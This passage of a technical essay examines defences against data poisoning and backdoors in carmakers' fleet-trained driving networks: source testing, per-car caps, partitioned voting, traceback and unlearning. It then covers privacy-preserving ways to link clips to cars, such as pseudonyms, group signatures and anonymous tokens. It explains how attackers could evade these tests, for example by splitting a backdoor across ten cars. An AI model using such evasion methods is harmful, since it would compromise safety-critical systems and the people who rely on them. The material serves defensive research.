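where A is the accuracy, on the trusted examples, of a model trained on the data in brackets. The next test starts from what is left of D.

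When engineers have no trusted examples, they split each source's data at random into a training half and a test half. They again train with and without the source, but they also leave its data out of the test half, because an attacker's false examples would otherwise raise the poisoned model's score. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated this with about 200 genuine points on a line, whose two categories met at 0, and 30 false points from one source. The false points moved the learned boundary to 2.84, and removing them from training moved it back to −0.20. This correction lowered measured accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent when the false points were still in the test half, but raised it from 82 to 93 per cent when they were removed from that half too.

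In an experiment on artificial data with ten honest and two dishonest devices, poison lowered accuracy by about 20 per cent. With 280 trusted examples, the source test recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but with fewer than 120 it was no better than no defence. In another run, with 50 examples per device and one device in ten compromised, the source test lowered accuracy from 85.8 per cent to 83.4 per cent, presumably because it had dropped honest devices.

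*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), by the same group, adds a threshold to reduce such mistakes. The group left out one source's worth of honest data 20 times and measured how much accuracy changed each time. They then dropped a source only if removing it improved accuracy by more than the mean of these changes plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, this rule would still drop about 16 per cent of honest sources, or 16,000 cars in a fleet of 100,000. A carmaker would need a stricter threshold, which would let more poison through.

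The newer version improved accuracy even when 70 per cent of the devices were compromised, provided it had trusted examples, but without them it stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned. These tests used small classifiers, and every compromised device sent only poisoned data. A real attacker would probably drive normally most of the time, so the car would have a smaller total effect on accuracy.

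Attackers with two devices can also use one to protect the other. In another simulation, device A moved the boundary from its true position at 0 to 4.54, and device B contributed false points between the two. Removing A's data moved the boundary back, so the model's predictions no longer matched B's false points. Measured accuracy fell from 89 to 78 per cent, which made A look like a useful contributor. The test could still catch B, so the researchers suggest checking every device again whenever one fails. That raises the number of training runs from roughly k to k², where k is the number of devices.

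Even k runs are too many for a fleet of 100,000 cars. The 2018 paper proposes comparing each source against a random 10 to 20 others instead of the whole collection, but nobody could train a driving network from scratch on the clips of 20 cars. Engineers would have to fine-tune an existing network, or test larger groups first, such as all cars in one town, and test individual cars only if a group looks suspicious.

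### Why a backdoor passes the accuracy test

Both papers tested attacks that lower overall accuracy. A backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary examples, so removing its source barely changes that accuracy. In the steering example, the models trained with and without the attacker's clips score the same on the trusted examples if none of those examples includes a yellow post.

An attacker can even make the car look valuable by sending fifty good recordings of rare events along with the staged ones. The network performs worse without this car's data, so the car passes the test.

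Engineers who suspect yellow posts can add examples of them to the trusted set, but testing one car at a time may still fail. Suppose that 250 poisoned clips are enough for a backdoor, a number taken from work on language models, and that the attacker has placed 50 in each of ten cars' data. Removing any one car's data leaves 450 poisoned clips, so the backdoor works as well as before and each car appears harmless. Engineers would see a difference only if they removed the data from several of these cars together.

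### Limiting what one car can contribute

A cap on the number of clips per car can limit poisoning without anyone having to judge which cars are honest. In the earlier example, an attacker added 100 staged clips to 2,000 honest ones of deer on wet roads, which made the network steer 0.48 degrees wrong. Suppose that all the staged clips came from one car and that no honest car sent more than three. A cap of three would then remove 97 staged clips and no honest ones, reducing the staged share from 4.8 to 0.15 per cent and the steering error to 0.015 degrees. To get 100 clips past the cap, the attacker would need 34 cars.

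The cap has to apply to each situation separately. A limit of 100 clips per car across the whole dataset would have let every staged deer clip through. The cap also has to account for oversampling, since training on three clips 50 times each gives them as much weight as 150 clips used once each.

Instead of deleting clips, engineers can reduce their weight in the loss:

w_i = min( 1, m / n_v )

Here m is the cap and n_v is the number of clips of that situation from car v. Each of the attacker's 100 clips gets a weight of 0.03, so together they count as three. Weighting keeps more variety from honest drivers than deletion does, and it reduces the steering error from false labels without a cue just as much. It is weaker against a backdoor, because a flexible network can still learn all 100 clips with the yellow post, though more slowly, without getting any honest clip wrong.

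Caps exclude useful data when honest contributions are uneven. A night-shift ambulance driver in the country may record more deer in a month than a hundred city drivers do in a year, and a cap of three clips per car would discard most of that footage. A cap per car also does little against an attacker who controls a rental fleet or has found a flaw that gives access to thousands of other people's cars.

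### Many models and a vote

Caps reduce an attacker's influence but don't prove that it is too small to matter. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that provides such a proof. The method splits the training samples into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every new input. The paper divides the data by sample, but the same argument works if the data is divided by car.

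Suppose the carmaker trains 100 models. It hashes each car's identifier, divides the result by 100, and uses the remainder to choose the one model that receives all of that car's clips. A malicious car can send whatever it likes, but it affects only that model. At worst, the model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which takes one vote from the first and gives one to the second. If the leader has n_1 votes and the runner-up n_2, r malicious cars cannot change the result as long as

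n_1 − r > n_2 + r, or r < (n_1 − n_2) / 2

If 70 models answer "stop sign", 25 answer "speed limit" and 5 answer something else, the limit is 22.5. With 22 malicious cars, the vote could narrow to 48 against 47, but "stop sign" would still win. A 23rd could reverse it. (In a tie, Levine and Feizi choose the category that comes first in a fixed order, which can lower the limit by one in other cases but not in this one.)

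The carmaker does not know whether some of the cars behind the 70 votes are already malicious, but the argument also works in reverse. If at most 22 cars in the training data are malicious, replacing their clips with honest ones could not have changed the answer.

Assigning clips separately would lose this protection. One car could then send 23 clips to 23 different models and possibly swing the vote alone. If the assignment is effectively random, 100 staged deer clips would reach about 63 of the 100 models. An attacker with an altered car could even choose which model each clip reaches. Levine and Feizi assign images by the sum of their pixel values, so slightly brightening one pixel sends the image to a different model.

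The guarantee applies to each input separately, including a stop sign with a yellow sticker, and engineers don't have to know what the cue is. This is a large advantage over testing sources by their accuracy. But the guarantee is only that the answer will be the same as it would have been without the malicious cars' data, and models trained without that data can also misread a sign with a sticker.

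The table shows results for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The guarantee column gives the number of samples an attacker can add or remove while at least half of the test images are still provably classified correctly. The total training time on one graphics processor is the published time per model multiplied by the number of models.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee | Total training time |
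|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is about half the number of models, but leaves each model less data to learn from. The traffic-sign set has about 900 images per category, which gives 18 to each of 50 models or nine to each of 100. With nine images each, most of the models are wrong most of the time. A carmaker that divided 2,000 clips of deer on wet roads among 100 models would have 20 clips for each, so the method is likely to work worst for the rare situations that are easiest to poison. *Improved Certified Defenses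 against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a stronger version, but spreading a few rare clips over many models remains difficult.

The guarantees are better if only labels can be false. In a variant for that case, every model trains on all the images without their labels, then uses the labels for only its own part of the data. With 400 models, the vote on traffic signs was 95.8 per cent accurate, and at least half of the test images kept their correct answer despite 176 flipped labels. This variant could help against dishonest annotators, particularly if each annotator's labels all went to one model, but it assumes that the images are genuine.

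Training many models takes less computation than one might expect, because each clip goes to only one of them. Running them is the bigger problem, because a car with 100 models has to process every camera frame 100 times on a computer that was probably designed to run one network. A carmaker could instead run the models on its servers, where a delay does no harm, and use their vote to label clips automatically. The guarantee would then cover those labels but not a network trained on them.

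The proof also requires that one car's data cannot affect the other 99 models, but in a normal fleet pipeline it can do so by several routes. If all the models start from a network trained on the whole fleet's clips, a malicious car may already have influenced every one of them. Its influence can also spread through deduplication, if a staged clip displaces an honest clip from another car at the same place, or through active learning, if strange clips use up the labelling budget. Engineers would have to select and label clips separately for each model, and start from a network not trained on fleet data. They would also have to fix the random numbers used in training, or a model's vote could change even when its training data had not.

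The models cannot vote on a steering angle as they would on a category, but the car could take the median of their predictions. With 101 models, r malicious cars could move the median by at most r places in the sorted list of predictions the models would make without poisoning. If those predictions are close together, the steering angle changes only slightly.

### From a failure back to the clips

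Poisoned data sometimes gets through, and the carmaker learns of it when a car misreads a sign. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for tracing such an error back to the training samples that caused it. Engineers supply the misread image, the wrong answer, the network and the complete training set. The software groups training samples by how they affect the network's parameters. It then uses approximate unlearning to find groups that did not contribute to the error, rules them out, and repeats this on the rest until only the responsible samples remain.

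Judging samples one at a time works poorly, because poisoned samples usually act as a group and each contributes little alone. Shan and colleagues tested influence functions, which estimate the effect of a single training sample. On a CIFAR-10 backdoor, less than 69 per cent of the samples this method flagged were poisoned, and it found less than 69 per cent of the poisoned samples. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Their own method found over 96.8 per cent of the poisoned samples across six kinds of attack on image classification and malware detection, and over 98.4 per cent of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

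At those rates, tracing a hundred poisoned clips would produce about 97 correct hits and one or two false ones. The detector in the earlier example raised 10,000 false alarms in the same collection. Traceback is much easier because it starts with a known error, although its accuracy could well drop when only one clip in ten thousand is poisoned.

It also needs that known error, and a car that overlooks a stop sign may not have recorded the error. Some errors have causes other than poisoning. Someone may have put up a sign designed to fool an unpoisoned network, or the network may be bad at reading signs in the rain.

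The traceback identifies clips, and the carmaker needs its provenance records to link them to a source. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look directly for malicious contributors in systems where each device trains on its own data. In a fleet, the source of a poisoned clip may be innocent. If somebody pushed a dummy cyclist in front of twenty passing cars, the records would lead to twenty honest drivers. The clips would all come from the same street, so engineers should compare places and dates before accusing anyone.

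### Going back to a clean version

Once engineers know which clips are false, they can install the last software version from before the attack and train a new network without those clips. If the first clip from a malicious car arrived on 3 March, every network trained before that date is free of its influence. A signed record of each dataset version shows which networks were trained later. The older software lacks any improvements made since, so a carmaker has to weigh a known backdoor against drawbacks such as worse detection of motorcycles for a few weeks. Engineers also must relabel any clips that the poisoned network auto-labelled.

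Retraining works only if nearly all of the poison has been found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1 per cent of the training data was manipulated and the researchers knew 80 per cent of the manipulated samples. Retraining without the known samples did not remove the harm, because the new network learned the same error from the remaining fifth.

Linking clips from the same car helps most in removing the poisoned clips that a traceback misses. Suppose a traceback finds 80 of 100 staged clips, and all 80 came from the same four cars. Deleting everything those cars sent removes the other 20 too, provided the attacker used no other cars. It may also discard a few hundred honest clips, but that hardly matters in a collection of a million.

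### Unlearning without retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain samples, using a fraction of the computation that retraining would take. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on an image classifier and a small language model. No method removed every kind of poison, even when given a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training.

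The simplest method is to continue training on the clean data, and it worked well against poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. Poisoning 2.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy to 69.6 per cent, and further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7 per cent. A network retrained without the poison reached 89.2 per cent. The method usually failed against gradient matching, an attack that aims to make the network misclassify one particular image.

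The steering example suggests why. The poisoned network had learned an extra angle of a + b·s, with a = 0 for the bend and b = 10 for the yellow post. On an honest clip without the post, s is 0 and the squared loss is

(a + b·0)² = a²

The slope of this loss with respect to b is zero, so training on more clean clips without the post will not change b. Retraining from scratch avoids the problem because b starts near zero and nothing raises it. Pawelczyk and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple linear model, where the change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the corrections from clean data. They also found that poison moves a model further than the same number of ordinary samples, so undoing it takes more steps.

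Removing the poison's effect therefore seems to require using the poisoned samples themselves. Gradient ascent does this by running the usual correction backwards on them:

θ ← θ + η · ∇ℓ( f_θ(x_p), y_p )

where x_p is a poisoned sample and y_p its label. It reduced the effect of gradient matching on the image classifier but did not achieve a similar improvement on the language model. In the tests on general damage, it left the image classifier guessing, with 10 per cent accuracy on ten categories.

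Engineers may not notice that unlearning has failed. They usually check whether the network still responds to the deleted samples as if it had been trained on them, for example with an unusually low loss, and most of the eight methods did well on this check. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter one. They added faint random noise to some training images before training and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they could still detect traces of that noise in the network's responses to those images.

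More encouragingly, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that a method called SSD removed a BadNets backdoor even though the researchers had identified only a tenth of the poison. SSD weakens the parameters that matter much more for the deleted samples than for the rest of the data. This can also make the network less accurate, and Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent with a modified version. However, a BadNets trigger is a conspicuous patch, and SSD, like the other seven methods, did not remove every kind of poison. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned networks can differ from retrained ones even if all the data were clean, and that small changes to the test images reveal the difference.

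For now, carmakers have little reason to rely on unlearning, because they retrain their networks regularly anyway and can put older software back on the cars in the meantime. An attacker can also make unlearning take more computation. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, describes an attack on a kind of unlearning that tracks its own approximation error and retrains from scratch when the error grows too large. Removing the poisoned samples increases this error, so a contributor who sends such data and then asks for its deletion can force the developer to retrain from scratch.

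## Contributor privacy against traceability

Engineers can test, cap or recall clips by car only if they have a record of which clips came from the same car. BMW and Tesla promise not to keep such a record for training clips. Not keeping one makes it harder to reconstruct where a driver has been, but it also helps an attacker who spreads staged clips over a year.

### What carmakers keep

According to BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data*, its servers automatically delete the vehicle identification number (VIN) shortly after a clip arrives, so that nobody can trace the clip back to a specific vehicle. BMW keeps the exact GPS position and time with the clip for as long as it needs the clip for development. Partners and other manufacturers receive clips without any vehicle identification.

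In the short time before BMW deletes the VIN, its servers could check the car's signature, reject a car with a revoked certificate and count how many clips the car has sent that month. BMW doesn't mention any such checks. The car's certificate would also have to be deleted afterwards, because it identifies the car just as the VIN does. The server could then sign the clip to record that it passed the check on arrival.

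In the voting method with 100 separately trained models, all of a car's clips have to go to the same model. The server could also work out that model's number from the VIN, store it with the clip, and then delete the VIN. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, about 1,000 cars would share each number, so the number alone would not identify a car.

Tesla keeps the VIN with safety-event clips, sometimes with the time and location, to help emergency services and assess the vehicle. It promises not to link fleet learning clips to the owner or the car, but does not explain how it separates them. For shared data in general, Tesla lists three possibilities: it never logs personal data, it removes personal data before the car sends a report, or it applies unspecified "privacy preserving techniques".

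Volkswagen's rule for the VIN is less clear. Its *Datenschutzerklärung zur Entwicklung von Fahrsystemen zur Steigerung der allgemeinen Verkehrssicherheit* lists location among the data the company processes and states that the company cannot assign the data to a person without further information. It does not state whether Volkswagen deletes the VIN, replaces it with a pseudonym or leaves it with the clip. The rule may be in the consent text that owners see, since the policy seems to be mainly for people outside the car. Audi's *Privacy Notice for the Development of Driving Systems* explicitly addresses pedestrians and other bystanders.

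The table separates what the companies state from what follows for defences against poisoning.

| Data | Stated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| BMW clips | VIN deleted soon after arrival; time and place kept | No testing, weighting or recall by car later; caps only if the server counts on arrival |
| Tesla fleet learning clips | Not linked to owner or vehicle | The same limits; checks on arrival may be possible |
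| Tesla safety-event clips | Linked to the VIN | All defences by car remain possible |
| Volkswagen clips | Location kept; no rule on the VIN | Depends on whether the VIN or a pseudonym stays |

BMW can still group clips by place and date, which would reveal a scene staged repeatedly in one street. Deletion mainly helps an attacker with a car, who can stage each scene in a different village.

### Why places and times identify people

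*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. The researchers picked a few random points from one person's trace and checked whether anyone else's trace contained them all. Four points singled out 95 per cent of the people, and two singled out more than half. Making the times and locations less precise reduced these shares only slowly.

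Even without a name attached, a unique trace can be linked to you. A colleague who knows where you were on four occasions could find your trace in the data and see everywhere else you had been. Two places are often enough. Golle and Partridge calculated in 2009 that the median American worker is the only one who lives and works in their particular pair of census blocks. With the larger census tracts, the median number of workers who share a pair is 21.

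A BMW clip gives a more precise location than a phone record. If an honest driver sends one clip a month, a permanent identifier would link the clips into a trace of twelve exact points a year, some of them probably near home or work. Deleting the identifier leaves twelve separate points among those of every other driver, which is the main benefit of deletion and a large one.

Such data can also leak. In December 2024, *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible on the internet. The data included precise locations for about 460,000 of them. A permanent identifier would also make an archive more useful to the police or to the other side in a lawsuit. Volkswagen lists criminal prosecution and civil claims among its possible uses of recordings.

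Deleting the VIN does not remove every link between clips. Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues (2016), in *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, recorded sensor data from 15 people who drove the same car. Their software told all 15 apart without error when trained on most of each person's driving, and it did very well even with the brake pedal alone. BMW's clips include the brake pedal position. Telling 100,000 drivers apart would be harder, especially from two-minute clips, which contain little driving. Slight differences between a camera's pixels also leave a faint, constant pattern in every picture. Forensic experts use this pattern to match a photo to a camera, although video compression weakens it.

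Engineers could use the same traces to find other clips from a malicious car, but doing so would undo the separation that BMW promised its customers.

### Anonymous and pseudonymous data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. Whether data are anonymous depends on all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. Pseudonymous data replace the person's name with a substitute, such as "car 7f3a", and somebody separately keeps the information that links the substitute to the person. The data remain personal for anyone who can use that information.

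The same file can be personal data for one company and not for another. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the truck maker Scania, that a VIN is personal data for anyone who has reasonable means of linking it to a person. In 2025 it ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymous data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. A supplier that receives clips marked "car 7f3a" might have no way to identify the owner, unless the footage shows something identifying, such as the owner's driveway.

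BMW's clips are probably still personal data after the deletion, because an exact place and time can be used to identify a driver. The people filmed could also make the clips personal data, though BMW argues that it can hardly identify them, partly because the car masks faces and number plates as far as possible. Nicolas reported, however, that cars may send unaltered video from mid-September 2026, which would weaken this argument. BMW itself treats the recordings as personal data and bases its use of them on its legitimate interests. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, accepts in principle that developers of driving functions can have such an interest.

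Two rules in Article 5 of the GDPR favour deletion. One limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation), and the other limits how long a company may keep the data in a form that identifies people. A network can learn to recognise a cyclist without the VIN of the car that filmed the cyclist, so the VIN is unnecessary if training is the only purpose.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that no longer needs to identify people for its purpose does not have to keep or collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access and erasure, do not apply unless that person supplies enough information to be identified.

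In a notice about its test vehicles, BMW claims that the law prevents it from processing additional data to identify people in the recordings, but Article 11 only frees it from having to do so. BMW argues more convincingly in another notice that collecting more data for this purpose would conflict with data minimisation.

### The case for keeping a link

Article 11 can leave contributors with less control over their own recordings. Suppose an iX3 owner wants BMW to delete every clip from her car. BMW cannot find a scene without its place, time and situation, and she probably doesn't know which of last year's hard stops triggered an upload. Volkswagen Group lets customers revoke their consent at any time, but under the general rules in Volkswagen's policy, revocation affects only future data.

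Receipts could solve this problem without an identifier on the server. For each clip, the car would generate a long random number r, keep it, and upload only its digest H(r) with the clip. To have the clips deleted, the owner would tell the car to send all its numbers, and the server would delete the clips with matching digests. Until then, nobody could tell that the clips came from the same car. An attacker would not send the numbers, so receipts help with erasure but not with recalling poisoned data.

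Recalling one car's clips requires a link between them that works without the contributor's cooperation. Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to secure personal data, and the regulation's recitals recognise network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. A carmaker could argue that protecting a braking network from poisoning is a separate purpose that requires knowing which clips came from the same car.

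The argument depends on the word "necessary". There is no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a carmaker's training data, and a permanent VIN on every clip would expose all contributors to guard against a few attackers. If a weaker link protects against them almost as well, the permanent one is hard to justify. Regulators have not publicly settled this question. BayLDA's *Datenschutzbehörden im Austausch mit der Volkswagen AG über neuartige Datenverarbeitung in Kundenfahrzeugen* (2024) names the driver's consent as the central condition and mentions further data protection questions without listing them.

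A company that keeps the link can find a contributor's clips, so it can no longer rely on Article 11 and has to answer requests for access and erasure. This extra work may be one reason deleting the link appeals to carmakers.

### One car and 104 staged clips

Suppose an attacker's car sends two staged clips of a deer on a wet road every week for a year. With a permanent identifier, the carmaker sees one group of 104 clips. With a pseudonym that changes every week, it sees 52 groups of two. If the identifier is deleted, it sees 104 clips that appear unrelated.

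If the carmaker accepts at most three deer clips from each contributor, the permanent identifier lets it reject 101 of the 104. With weekly pseudonyms, all 104 pass, because no pseudonym has more than two clips.

Recall works much better. Suppose the carmaker discovers the attack, a traceback finds 80 per cent of the staged clips, and engineers delete those clips and everything else in the same groups. With weekly pseudonyms, a staged clip survives only if the traceback missed both of that week's staged clips. If the misses are independent, about 4 of the 104 staged clips are expected to survive (104 · 0.2 · 0.2).

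| Record | Groups | Other clips found from one known clip | Clips left after the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | 1 of 104 | 103 | 0 |
| Weekly pseudonym | 52 of 2 | 1 | about 4 |
| Deletion | 104 of 1 | 0 | about 21 |

Two clips from the same week could resemble each other, so the misses may not be independent, and the estimate of four is optimistic. Even four clips could matter if they contain a backdoor trigger.

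Pairs of clips sent by the same car in the same week can also reveal the attacker before any accident. Suppose 100,000 cars send a total of 2,000 honest deer clips a year. If the clips are spread at random, the whole fleet should produce only about 0.4 honest pairs a year, while the attacker produces 52. The real number of honest pairs would be higher, because some drivers commute through a forest and meet deer more often. An attacker who knows that pairs are checked can also avoid them by sending one clip a week.

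An honest driver loses little privacy through weekly pseudonyms. Someone who sends twelve clips a year at random times will send two or more in the same week about once a year. The attacker sends many more clips than most people, and so leaves larger groups of clips under the same pseudonym.

### Weekly pseudonyms made on the server

The simplest way to get such pseudonyms requires no change to the cars. When a clip arrives, the server calculates

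P = H( K ‖ VIN ‖ week )

where K is a secret key, stores P with the clip, and deletes the VIN. A plain hash without K would be useless, because anyone with a list of the fleet's 100,000 VINs could hash all of them and look for a match.

The carmaker should not hold K, but could give it to an independent trustee, who runs the calculation on separate hardware and returns only P. If engineers later confirm that a clip from week 14 is poisoned, they send the trustee its pseudonym. The trustee hashes each VIN with week 14 until one matches, then calculates that car's pseudonyms for the other 51 weeks. This takes about 100,000 hashes, less than a second on an ordinary computer. The carmaker gets back all 104 of the car's clips without learning which other clips share a car.

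A trustee can limit how far back such searches go by destroying old keys. If the key changes each quarter and the trustee keeps only the latest four, a car's uploads from two years ago can no longer be connected.

Drivers still have to trust the server to delete the VIN, as BMW's customers do today. The cryptographic designs described below reduce the need for that trust. None of the three carmakers mentions these designs in its privacy notices, and there seems to be no public example of a fleet that uses one for training data.

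### Certificates with linkage values

Cars that broadcast their position and speed to each other pose a similar problem. Other cars must be able to verify that a warning comes from a real vehicle, but nobody should be able to track that vehicle by its certificate. Engineers in the United States developed the Security Credential Management System to meet both needs. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues described it in 2018. Each car gets about 20 certificates a week and switches between them.

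Every certificate contains a linkage value, which looks random but lets the system revoke all of a car's certificates at once. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, each choose a secret seed for the car and hash it once a week:

s_1(i) = H( s_1(i−1) )    and    s_2(i) = H( s_2(i−1) )

Each authority uses its seed for week i to calculate a number for certificate j. A third organisation combines the two numbers into the linkage value and puts it in the certificate:

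v(i, j) = F( s_1(i), j ) ⊕ F( s_2(i), j )

F is an encryption-like function and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. Neither authority can calculate v alone, and the organisation that issues the certificates doesn't know which ones go to the same car.

If a car misbehaves in week 30, the authorities publish s_1(30) and s_2(30). Anyone can then calculate the car's linkage values for week 30 and, by hashing further, for every later week. Nobody can calculate them for earlier weeks, because that would mean reversing the hash function. This protects the earlier privacy of an honest owner whose car somebody hacked in week 30.

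This protection hides clips from before the discovery, which are the ones the carmaker wants to find when training data has been poisoned. To make them traceable, the two authorities would have to keep the older seeds and release the week 1 seeds to the carmaker. They could then decide case by case how far back a recall may go.

The 20 simultaneous certificates make a car hard to follow, but a malicious car can use them to pose as 20 contributors. A car that uploads two clips a week needs only one certificate a week, which would limit it to one pseudonym.

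The signatures and certificates take up a few hundred bytes, which is trivial next to a video. The main expense is running several independent organisations, each with its own staff and servers. If one carmaker ran them all, it could link all the information they hold. Pilot projects in New York, Tampa and Wyoming used the system for safety messages between vehicles.

### Group signatures

With a group signature, a car can prove to the server that it belongs to the fleet without revealing which car it is. Each car signs its clips with its own secret key, and the server checks the signatures with one public key shared by the whole fleet. If a clip needs to be traced, a separate party called the opener can find out which car signed it.

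In a design that Boneh, Boyen and Shacham published in 2004, part of each car's key is a number A that is unique to that car. For each clip, the car picks fresh random numbers a and b and includes A in the signature in encrypted form:

T_1 = u^a,    T_2 = v^b,    T_3 = A · h^(a+b)

The values u, v and h are public. The opener knows secret exponents x and y for which u^x = v^y = h, so it can calculate T_1^x = h^a and T_2^y = h^b, divide T_3 by both, and get A. The signature also contains a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the encrypted A belongs to a genuine member and reveals nothing else. Because a and b change with each signature, two signatures from one car look unrelated.

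This keeps outsiders without a key out of the collection, but it doesn't limit what a member can do. The server can't tell that the attacker's 104 clips came from one member, so it can't apply a per-member cap. To recall them, the opener would have to open the signature on every clip in the archive, and would learn where all the other contributors had been. Traceable signatures, a variant from the same year by Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung, avoid this. The authority can release a secret for one member that lets the carmaker find only that member's signatures.

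A signature in the 2004 design took fewer than 200 bytes, although today's security standards require somewhat longer ones. Checking it takes more computation than checking an ordinary signature, but this hardly matters for a server that receives a clip of several hundred megabytes. The difficulty is again organisational, because someone has to be the opener and everyone else has to trust them.

### Direct anonymous attestation

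Direct anonymous attestation has no opener. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen proposed it in 2004 so that a security chip could prove it was genuine without identifying itself. The standards for trusted platform modules include it, and Intel used a variant for years to attest software on its processors.

The chip holds a secret number f that the manufacturer has certified without learning it. When it signs, it also calculates a pseudonym from f and a base B, which both sides derive from an agreed text such as "training clips, week 14":

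P = B^f mod p

For an example with small numbers, let p be 23 and f be 6. If the text for week 14 gives B = 5, the pseudonym is 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. If the text for week 15 gives B = 7, the pseudonym is 7⁶ mod 23 = 4. Every clip the car sends in week 14 carries the pseudonym 8, and the chip proves that it used its certified f, so it can't choose another pseudonym. With realistically large numbers, nobody can tell that the two pseudonyms came from the same chip.

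The agreed text determines which clips the server can link. If the text is "week 14", the server can group a car's clips from that week, and if it is "2026", those from the whole year. If the text changes with every clip, the server can't link any of them. The carmaker could also use a separate text for each situation, such as "animals, 2026", to limit how many animal clips it accepts from each car without linking them to that car's cyclist clips. The car would then have to assign each clip to a situation before sending it. Owners would also need a way to check the text, because a carmaker that never changed it would have a permanent identifier for each car.

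A Sybil attacker needs a genuine chip for every pseudonym in a given week. But if the attacker's clips are discovered in week 14, nobody can find those from week 13 unless the carmaker obtains the chip's secret, f. This could happen if the attacker extracts f and sells it online. The carmaker could then calculate B^f for every week and recall all of that chip's clips.

### Upload tokens and rate limits

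A carmaker that only wants to limit the number of uploads doesn't need to link them. It can give every car a few anonymous tokens a week and accept one clip per token.

Blind signatures make this possible. In the small RSA example used earlier, n is 33, the public exponent is 3 and the secret exponent is 7. The car chooses the token 4 and a random number, 2. It multiplies 4 by 2³ and sends the result, 32, to the carmaker along with its VIN. The carmaker checks that the car hasn't used up its allowance, signs the 32 by calculating 32⁷ mod 33, which is again 32, and returns it. The car divides by 2 and gets 16, which is a valid signature on 4. Later it uploads a clip with the token 4 and the signature 16. The carmaker has never seen either number, so it knows that some car had permission but not which one.

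The car should fetch its tokens at the start of the week, because the carmaker could otherwise match a token request to an upload made a few seconds later. It should also upload through a relay that hides its network address. Apple has used similar tokens, based on the Privacy Pass protocol, since 2022. Websites use them to check that a request comes from a genuine device, so the device's owner doesn't have to solve a CAPTCHA.

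With a periodic credential, the car doesn't have to fetch new tokens. In a 2006 design by Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, the car gets one credential with a secret s and may use it n times in each period, such as a week. For its jth upload in period t, it sends the serial number F(s, t, j) and proves that it calculated this number correctly and that j is between 1 and n. A car that has used all n numbers has to repeat one to upload again, and the server detects the repeat.

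The repetition also reveals the car. Along with each serial number, the car sends T = ID + R · c, where R is a number that the server picks and c is a secret value that depends on s, t and j. A single T reveals nothing, because any ID fits with some c. Suppose the car reuses a serial number, and the server receives T = 27 for R = 2 and T = 32 for R = 3. The difference means that c is 5, so the ID is 17. (The real scheme does this arithmetic in exponents.)

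A limit of one clip a week would halve the attacker's total to 52, and one a month would reduce it to 12. Honest drivers with more clips than the limit allows would lose the extra ones. Nothing links the clips that get through, so the carmaker can't recall them, and an attacker who stays under the limit never reveals the ID. I think this makes tokens a better choice for phone apps, where thousands of fake devices are the main threat, than for cars, where the attacker has one real vehicle and plenty of time.

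### Proofs for blurred images

Blurring a face in a clip invalidates the car's signature. The carmaker can check the original and log the edit, but a development partner that receives only the blurred clip has to trust the carmaker that the clip is genuine.

Hashing is enough if the carmaker covers faces completely instead of blurring them. The car divides each frame into small tiles, hashes each tile together with its own random number, and signs the root of a Merkle tree over all the digests. To hide a face, the carmaker removes the tiles that show it and leaves their digests in place. The partner can recalculate the root and verify that every remaining tile is original. The random numbers stop anyone from testing guesses about a removed tile against its digest.

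Blurring requires a zero-knowledge proof. Without showing the original frame, the carmaker proves that it has one with a valid signature and that blurring part of it produces the published frame. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) generated such proofs for 30-megapixel photos. When the signer had as little computing power as a camera, a proof took just over 13 minutes and cost about 54 US cents in rented computing time.

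A two-minute video clip at ten frames a second has 1,200 frames. At two megapixels each, they contain as many pixels as 80 such photos, so at the same rate the proof would take about 17 hours and cost 43 dollars. Proofs for a million clips would cost 43 million dollars, and compression would complicate them further. A carmaker could instead prove a few random frames of each clip, but an attacker might then alter the others.

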